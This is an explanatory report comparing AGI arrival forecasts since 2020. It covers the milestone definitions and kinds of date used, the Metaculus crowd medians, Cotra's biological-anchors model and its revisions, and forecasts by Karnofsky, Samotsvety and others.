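# Stated AGI arrival dates from AI-risk forecasters, frontier lab leaders and effective accelerationists since 2020

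## What a stated AGI date measures, and who the three camps are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. People have been predicting when it will arrive for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would come by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and he has kept to that date, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Since 2020, predictions have become much more frequent and have come from more people: those who warn about AI, those who build it and those who want it built sooner. Many have revised their dates several times.

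The dates are hard to compare because two people who both say "2030" may have different events in mind, or one may mean an even chance and the other only a possibility.

### Why GPT-3 set off a round of new dates

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. Its ability to handle new tasks surprised people. A user could type a few examples, such as English phrases with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern with no further training. GPT-2 mostly could not do this, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). GPT-3 even beat the best specialised systems on some tasks, though it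 fell short of them on others.

This mattered for forecasts because if AGI mostly required larger models, a forecaster could estimate a date from budgets and chip prices, whereas nobody could predict when someone would have a missing new idea. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had thought that further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that and the gains kept coming at the same rate. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from that summer, put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a model a hundred times larger looked affordable.

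*My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) revises one machine-learning researcher's AGI dates. Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. On 18 August 2020 he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, and kept the 90% date at 2070. The 50% date moved only five years earlier, but five years had also passed, so the years remaining fell from 35 to 25. One reason for the change was that he now credited computing power with about 65% of progress, up from half. He had already changed his mind before people began trying out GPT-3, but its release prompted him to write down his reasons. He also admitted that the specific years came from gut feeling, as do many dates given by people who are less open about it.

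### The three camps

Risk forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive because they think its arrival could end very badly. Ajeya Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, when Filan (2021) interviewed her about her draft report on AI timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, where he forecasts with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. In April 2025 they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also in this camp.

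The lab leaders run or founded the companies that build the most advanced systems: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk at xAI.

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, hold that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible. The movement began in 2022 with a few online posts. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and investors such as Marc Andreessen have taken up a similar cause. The movement's position on how fast AI should advance doesn't imply a date for AGI, so a supporter might expect it in 2027 or 2060, or decline to guess.

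The camps overlap. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher, according to the AI Futures Project. He left in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he could say little in public about where AI was going while he worked there, and that the sequel he had promised to an earlier scenario had to wait until he left. Jonas Vollmer, another member of his team, works at a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic.

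A person's camp is a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is, since lab leaders have also warned of catastrophe in much the same words as the risk forecasters. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still calls misalignment, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, a real risk. He also attacks "doomerism" and rejects the idea that catastrophe is inevitable.

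Stated dates are also subject to a selection effect, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to make a career of it, whether to build it or to guard against it. Lifland allowed for this in 2021 when he gave 2060 as his 50% date. If he was right, agreement between the camps is weaker evidence than it seems, since all of them draw on people attracted by the prospect of early AI.

### The milestones

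The term "AGI" is too vague for a useful forecast. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced it with narrower milestones, though it still uses the term for the whole set. The table lists milestones from least to most demanding. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which directions to pursue and which experiments to run.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
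| Weakly general AI | One system passes a short list of tests on the forecasting site Metaculus | The list itself |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI gets as much coding done alone as human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff on which everyone is as good as the top researcher |
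| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |

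The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supplies the plain wording for Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supplies it for Superhuman AI Researcher. The stricter tests for those two milestones and the two above them date from December 2025. Before that, the group's headline milestone was a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company's best programmers while being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Automated Coder requires much less efficiency, so dates for the two are not interchangeable.

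Parts of this order hold by definition, since a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder and a superintelligence easily passes the TED-AI test. Placing weakly general AI at the bottom is a judgement about difficulty. In 2020, Lifland gave weakly general AI a median date of 2041 on Metaculus. He thinks his date for AGI proper was probably later, but he kept no record of it.

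Forecasters disagree about how far apart these milestones are. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build its successors, so TED-AI or superintelligence would follow quickly. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The gap is too uncertain to convert a date for one milestone into a date for another by adding a fixed number of years.

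Cotra's 2020 forecast is for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone does not fit on this ladder because it is defined by AI's effect on the world, while every rung above weakly general AI is defined by what a system can do. Transformative AI could come after TED-AI if companies, regulators and power grids took years to adapt. It could also come first if many narrower systems together reshaped the economy before any one of them matched top experts at everything.

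Amodei's preferred term, "powerful AI", is also awkward because it combines several conditions. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks of days or weeks on its own. Amodei adds that the computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On intelligence alone, the definition matches or somewhat exceeds TED-AI. But "most relevant fields" is less demanding than "virtually all cognitive tasks", while the speed and number of copies exceed what TED-AI requires, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

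The wording of a question can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. These events sound similar, so a 69-year gap between them is hard to believe as a considered view. It is more likely that most of the experts had not thought much about the question, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

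Even one person's AGI dates can refer to different events from year to year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's AGI medians by year. The November 2020 entry, "2030", was the year by which he gave a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return". Mowshowitz uses that phrase for the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which might come before or after any given level of AI ability. The November 2023 entry, "2027", referred to the automation of 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote.

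### Four kinds of date

A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. It doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

A modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. It can fall well before the median, because AGI can't arrive before today but has no latest possible date, so the forecast usually has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 holds these views.

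| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later | 45%, spread over many years | – |

The modal year is 2027, since no other single year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster therefore sees only a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of the "most likely year". *AI 2027* likewise had a modal year of 2027 and later medians when it was published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, while his modal year did not change. Some newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how far the forecast had moved.

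A "could be as early as" claim gives the earliest date the speaker thinks possible. The forecaster in the table, for example, could truthfully say that AGI might come in 2026. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and added in the same sentence that it could be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported the early end of that range, saying that such systems may arrive within one to two years. If January 2028 passes without powerful AI, Amodei's sentence will still have been true. Such claims are therefore nearly impossible to score unless the speaker attaches odds. Amodei also wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, but he put no number on either.

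A company goal describes what the company plans to do, sometimes without a date. Altman gave no year when he wrote that OpenAI was setting its sights on superintelligence. A goal with a year is easier to check, but a company may choose an ambitious one to hurry its staff or impress investors, and its leaders may privately give it less than even odds.

Many people who give an AGI date don't specify what kind of date it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That prediction gives a latest date but no probability, so plotting it as a median would be a mistake. Some medians are also reconstructed from other forecasts. In early 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the AI Futures Project later converted to a median of "maybe something like 2050". The group also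 treats a bare year as the middle of that year unless it has better information, so small movements in its charts can come from rounding.

A forecast may also be conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their November 2026 forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. If governments or companies did, a late arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

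For these reasons, this report gives each date in the cases below with the day the speaker stated it, the milestone it refers to, and whether it is a median, a modal year, an earliest date or a goal. If the speaker left out any of these, the report keeps the speaker's own terms and notes what is missing.

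## The Metaculus crowd forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Two AGI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus have written criteria and a running median, so the three camps' forecasts can be compared against them. Metaculus isn't wholly independent of the camps, however. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who started it with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to make technologies such as AI safer.

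Anyone can sign up and forecast. Forecasters compete for accuracy rankings, medals and some cash prizes without staking money, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Forecasters answer a question about timing by drawing a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus keeps only the latest curve from each person, numbers these curves from oldest to newest, and gives curve n a weight proportional to e^√n. It then adds the weighted curves into a single curve and displays the median date. The range beside that date runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined curve.

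These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. About 1,900 people have forecast on the harder of the two AGI questions. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N new or revised forecasts can substantially change the result on a question with N forecasters, or about 44 here. The crowd's date can therefore shift within days of news. It can also jump when a few dozen newcomers disagree with the existing forecasters, even if nobody has changed their mind.

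Old forecasts count for less over time but are rarely withdrawn. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if its owner has not renewed it within 10% of the question's lifetime. Both AGI questions stay open until about 2200, so that limit is 18 years.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the points system Metaculus then used rewarded people for copying the crowd's median, even on questions they knew nothing about. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by doing only this. People who copied the median also tended not to update their forecasts. Metaculus has since replaced those points with scores that compare forecasters with one another or with a neutral baseline. But some of the 1,900 forecasts may still be copies, so the crowd probably contains fewer independent opinions than its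 size suggests.

The Metaculus crowd has a good record on shorter-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest, its combined forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. But 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, warns in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that skill at predicting next year's politics or economics may not carry over to a new technology years away. It also suspects that the people who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

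### The criteria of the two questions

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) set four tests that a typical college graduate could pass easily. "Anthony" is apparently Aguirre's username. Seven months later, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) set four harder tests. People usually call the two the weak and strong questions.

| | Weak question, opened 18 January 2020 | Strong question, opened 23 August 2020 |
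|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a test covering 57 subjects |
| Maths or coding | Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding test called APPS at the first attempt |
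| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need some knowledge of the world to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, is hard for AI because a player must take many correct steps before earning any points.

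The strong question's conversation test is "adversarial". In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, the instructions tell judges to ask "interesting and difficult questions".

On both questions, a single, unified system must pass every test. It should be able to explain its answer to a maths problem, for instance, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs. Both medians are forecasts of the date of public announcement, so a secret system would not count until the company revealed it.

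The strong question's criteria must have changed after it opened, because they include APPS, which came out nine months later, in May 2021. Forecasters in 2020 were therefore predicting a somewhat different event.

### The readings

The dates below come from stored copies of Metaculus pages and from people who quoted the figures at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from spring 2023, gives several of the early dates. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* quotes the July 2025 medians, and Longterm Wiki has a March 2026 copy of the strong question. "Years remaining" is the median date minus the date of the reading.

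**Weak question**

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – | 30 | The Decoder |
| Late 2020 | about 2032 | – | 12 | Forecasters' comments |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | – | 25 | Forecasters' comments |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – | 20 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | about 2036 | – | 14 | Forecasters' comments |
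| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | 3 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 – October 2029 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 – 2029 | 1 to 2 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 – May 2030 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | March 2026 – March 2031 | 1.8 | Barnett |
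| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 2.0 | Anthony |
| By 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| By 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | 1.1 | Metaculus |

**Strong question**

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 | – | 35 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | 8.5 | The Decoder |
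| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2033 | – | 8 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | – | 8.0 | Barnett |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 7.6 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 2029 – not given | 7 | 80,000 Hours |
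| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| By 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 | 6.6 | Metaculus |
| By 26 July 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | 4.3 | Metaculus |

The readings of 2032 and 2047 belong to the weak question, though its web address, which calls its subject simply "artificial general intelligence", makes them easy to credit to the strong one. Forecasters who discussed these figures in spring 2022 described four tasks that AI had almost solved already, which fits the weak question's SAT and Atari game much better than the strong question's robotic assembly. They also saw the median fall from about 2042 to 2036. According to The Decoder, the weak question stood at October 2042 around then, while the strong one stood at mid-2057.

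The last row in each table comes from a single undated copy, made between 15 May and 26 July 2026. It shows a question about Italy's gas storage on 15 May as already settled, and a search index had stored the same AGI figures by 26 July. The copy stored on 20 June has later medians and fewer comments, so it is older. Both copies predate the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, so neither can show how the crowd reacted to AI progress that autumn.

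### What moved the dates

The weak question's median fell from about 2050 to 2032 during 2020. GPT-3 is the obvious explanation, but the question began with only about 20 forecasters, so a few new ones could have moved the median by years. By October 2021 the median had climbed back to about 2047. One forecaster later wondered whether people had grown doubtful because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

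In spring 2022 the median forecast for weak AGI dropped six years, to 2036. Forecasters pointed to recent papers, and one suggested PaLM, Google's newly described large language model. Another suspected hype, because about 60 people had joined the question within days. Over the month the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If none of the original 284 had updated, the 70 newcomers would have had almost 90% of the weight in the median. The drop could therefore have happened without anyone revising their forecast, although some people surely did.

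The forecast for the strong question fell much further, from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from spring 2023, discussed when and why it fell. A chart there shows the median moving later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply. One commenter placed the turn in December 2021 but could not find a cause, since the obvious candidates, including PaLM, came out in February 2022 or later. Someone else suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, but thought the data too noisy to date the turn to a month.

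The best first-hand account in that discussion came from a participant who said that people outside the field had heard the same breathless claims about earlier products, including IBM's Watson, and could judge GPT-4 only once they could use it. The Decoder also wrote that the fall in the forecast was probably due to recent progress in language models. So GPT-4 very likely moved some forecasters in 2023, but much of the fall on the strong question came before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners could try the model.

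The same discussion contains a warning against reading too much into a trend. A straight line fitted to the whole series showed the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, and extending it gave an AGI date of 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the readings since 2022 gave 31 October 2023. The strong question was still open in mid-2026.

Starting in 2023, the weak question's median moved from January 2026 to June 2028 in a little over three years, so the forecast arrival of weakly general AI stayed about two years away for most of that time. The strong question's median swung more. It moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, while the number of forecasters grew by 62, and was back at 2033 by July. Those 62 newcomers alone could have held more than half the weight in February, so the dip may reflect who joined that winter.

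Forecasters have left few usable explanations for these later moves. In October 2025 the weak question's page listed factors that might affect the date and showed how many users had voted for each. A Chinese war over Taiwan had 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna had 22. Serious entries, on the reliability of AI agents and on delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, had one vote or none. The jump to earlier dates in mid-2026 is also dated too loosely to attribute to any one model.

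### "From 50 years to five"

A popular summary of the series is that, over four years, the crowd's estimate of the time to AGI fell from 50 years to five. 80,000 Hours makes this claim about the strong question, but calls the figure a mean in its chart caption and a median in the text.

The "five" is right only for February 2025, when the median forecast was 4 April 2030, just over five years away. By October the median was nearly eight years away again.

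The "50" is doubtful. It would put the 2020 median at 2070. The late-2020 reading of 2032, which would make the fall one from 12 years to five, is from the weak question, so it can't settle the matter. The forum chart is better evidence. Its straight line is at about 2054 in August 2020, when the strong question opened, or 33 years away. By early 2022, after a year of drifting later, the median was mid-2057, or 35 years away. The median may have reached 2070 in the first weeks, when few people had forecast, but it did not stay around 50 years away for long.

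Confusing the mean with the median could account for part of the gap. The strong question accepts dates as late as 2199, and a small chance of a very late arrival raises the mean far more than the median. In February 2025 the crowd put 1.7% on dates after 2199, which alone adds almost three years to the mean and barely affects the median. A chart that began with a mean and ended with a median would exaggerate the fall.

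Judging by the medians, the forecast time to AGI fell from about 35 years to about five between early 2022 and early 2025, with most of the drop in the first year, when it reached eight and a half. The choice of snapshot also affects the size of smaller moves. 80,000 Hours reports that the median rose by two years in the year to February 2026, but the rise is nearly three years if measured from the February 2025 snapshot and about one year if measured from the snapshot two months earlier.

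### Whether the criteria capture AGI

80,000 Hours considers the strong question too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, so a system could do every remote job and still fail to build the model car. It also considers the question too lenient because none of the four tests checks whether a system can pursue a long project or produce a new scientific insight, so a system could pass them all and be unable to do most remote jobs.

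The strong question could therefore be met before or after the TED-AI milestone, which covers only cognitive work. The two errors push the date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the question proving too lenient, but the market's outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

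The crowd's answers to related questions don't fit together well either. In mid-2026 it expected the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, while its medians for the weak and strong questions were 38 months apart. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence before a system that can pass the strong tests. The mismatch was larger in October 2025, when the two gaps were 33 and 68 months. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, and 357 people had answered the superintelligence question by mid-2026, compared with at least 1,800 on each of the others. Robotics might also explain some of the gap. Still, a participant in the 2023 forum discussion had already complained that the criteria rule out this ordering.

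The weak question shows how such tests can become hard to verify as they age. AI is commonly said to have passed three of its four tests, with only Montezuma's Revenge remaining. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market, offers some support for this, since one trader there bet against because of the game and the rule that one system must do everything. But the Loebner contest last ran in 2019, few outsiders can check whether a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and passes by three different systems would not count.

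The median for the weak question is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will arrange the right demonstration and Metaculus' administrators will accept it. A lab has little commercial reason to train its best model on a 1984 video game. In spring 2023 the crowd gave even odds that the question would resolve by January 2026, and it was still open in summer 2026. This counts mildly against the forecast, but it is poor evidence that AI progressed more slowly than the crowd expected.

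## AI-risk forecasters from GPT-3 to 2024

Ajeya Cotra released her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out. She used trends in computing to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and her median was about 2050. Over the next four years, other risk forecasters borrowed her approach, changed its numbers or criticized it.

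### How biological anchors gives a date

Cotra told Filan that she made "transformative" measurable by looking for AI that would let the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of the current 25 or so. She then narrowed the question to when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would do this once many copies were at work. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the answer is a soft upper bound on the date, because training one enormous model is a brute-force method and somebody may find a cheaper one. Cotra also saw reasons for delay, such as a shortage of suitable training data.

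The calculation counts floating-point operations, single steps of computer arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. It has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. He counted each firing as one to ten operations. Cotra raised the total tenfold for a model built with 2020 methods, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A camera, for example, has lower resolution than an eye and takes more energy to make.

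She then estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that size. Smaller models give a rough idea of how many parameters it would have and how many data points it would need to set them, but it is hard to decide what counts as a data point. A language model gets feedback after every word, but a model learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. Cotra called this delay the "effective horizon length". The model has to run for the whole delay to get one data point, so if the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times as much computation.

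Nobody knew which horizon would be needed, so Cotra used three ranges. She added three estimates based more directly on biology and gave each of the six "anchors" a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
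| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are much too low | – | 10% |

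Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave less weight to hypotheses in which transformative AI is cheap to build, because someone would probably have built it already if it cost only a million dollars. When she tried equal weights, the median hardly moved, but the chance of arrival within five or ten years changed a lot. That sensitivity was awkward because her employer, Open Philanthropy, mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years.

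The last step was to estimate when someone could pay for the required computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, the largest training budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. Together, these rates increase affordable effective computation about 2.5-fold a year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted estimates of required computation that is affordable by then.

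A rough calculation gives a date close to 2050. The median of the weighted estimates falls within the medium-horizon anchor, which requires about 300 billion times GPT-3's computation. At 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching that level takes 29 years from 2020. The full model gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she posted the draft, that the numbers were still very much in flux.

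### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040, which cut the years remaining from 30 to 18. She raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35% and gave a 15% chance by 2030.

Her most important reason was that she had chosen an easier milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. For example, if people needed ten more years to develop an AI scientist, automated researchers that sped up the field tenfold would shorten that to one year. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from the easier milestone, and would have happened even if AI had progressed exactly as she expected.

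The lower bar also meant that Cotra expected training to need less computation. She had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, which seemed to require long horizons. An AI that only had to write and test machine-learning code could do without that ability, so she gave more weight to short horizons and to something close to a scaled-up GPT-3. She also expected AI profits, and AI itself, to speed up research on chips and algorithms. Finally, she had found that her 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar buys was almost ten times too low.

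Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation, and less of it to events, although deep learning had kept improving with scale and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She worried that she might revise too little, because a large change would make her earlier work look unreasonable, or too much, because most of her friends already expected AI soon and kept telling her that her dates were too late.

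### The number that was most wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with data from 2020 to 2025. Alexander thinks she was right about most of the hard questions. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and she came close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected training efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200%.

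Alexander took the figures from a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's update of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra's long-run rates imply only 2.5-fold, perhaps because she expected spending to jump before 2025 and then slow down.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Most of the rest comes from companies running each training job for longer, which was not included in the model.

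Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part. Her main source compared six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test and could not do the same for transformative AI. Even the original rate is an efficiency gain of only about 68% a year. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements.

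When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, it gave an AGI date of 2030. The rough sum above gives 2031 with a growth rate of 10.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold. So one poorly researched number accounts for most of a twenty-year difference. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, had noticed a related flaw in the model, which used a single value for each rate of progress instead of a range. This is partly why the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as most forecasters now predict.

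### Karnofsky in 2021 and Samotsvety in 2023

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, combined Cotra's result with other evidence in *AI Timelines* and gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined it more loosely than Cotra, as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". A survey of AI researchers also implied about 50% by 2060, and he read biological anchors as giving 50% by 2055. A much more cautious method, which considered only how long and how hard people had been trying to build such AI, gave 13% by 2060.

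The 2036 figure predated all this work. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more within 20 years. Five years later he kept the year and roughly the same odds, although only 15 years remained. He admitted that no field of experts studied the question, but thought it would be a mistake to wait for one.

The forecasting group Samotsvety had a track record, though mostly on questions that resolved within a year. In January 2023 it published AGI forecasts from eight of its members. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who had better general knowledge than 95% of people and experts on hand to help. On average they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

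Samotsvety members' median forecasts ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Two late forecasts pulled the average up, and the middle forecast was about 2038. Samotsvety described its previous figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change. A few months earlier it had given a 32% chance by late 2042, and now it gave a 50% chance by 2041. Members said they had started to rely less on base rates for new technologies and more on picturing AI progress year by year. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest models.

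### One milestone, three dates

The forecasts so far use different definitions, so they can't show how much the forecasters disagreed. *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, allows a direct comparison because Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch) all answered the same question: when will AI be able to replace 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote?

| Forecaster | Median, from November 2023 | Implied year |
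|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Ege Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

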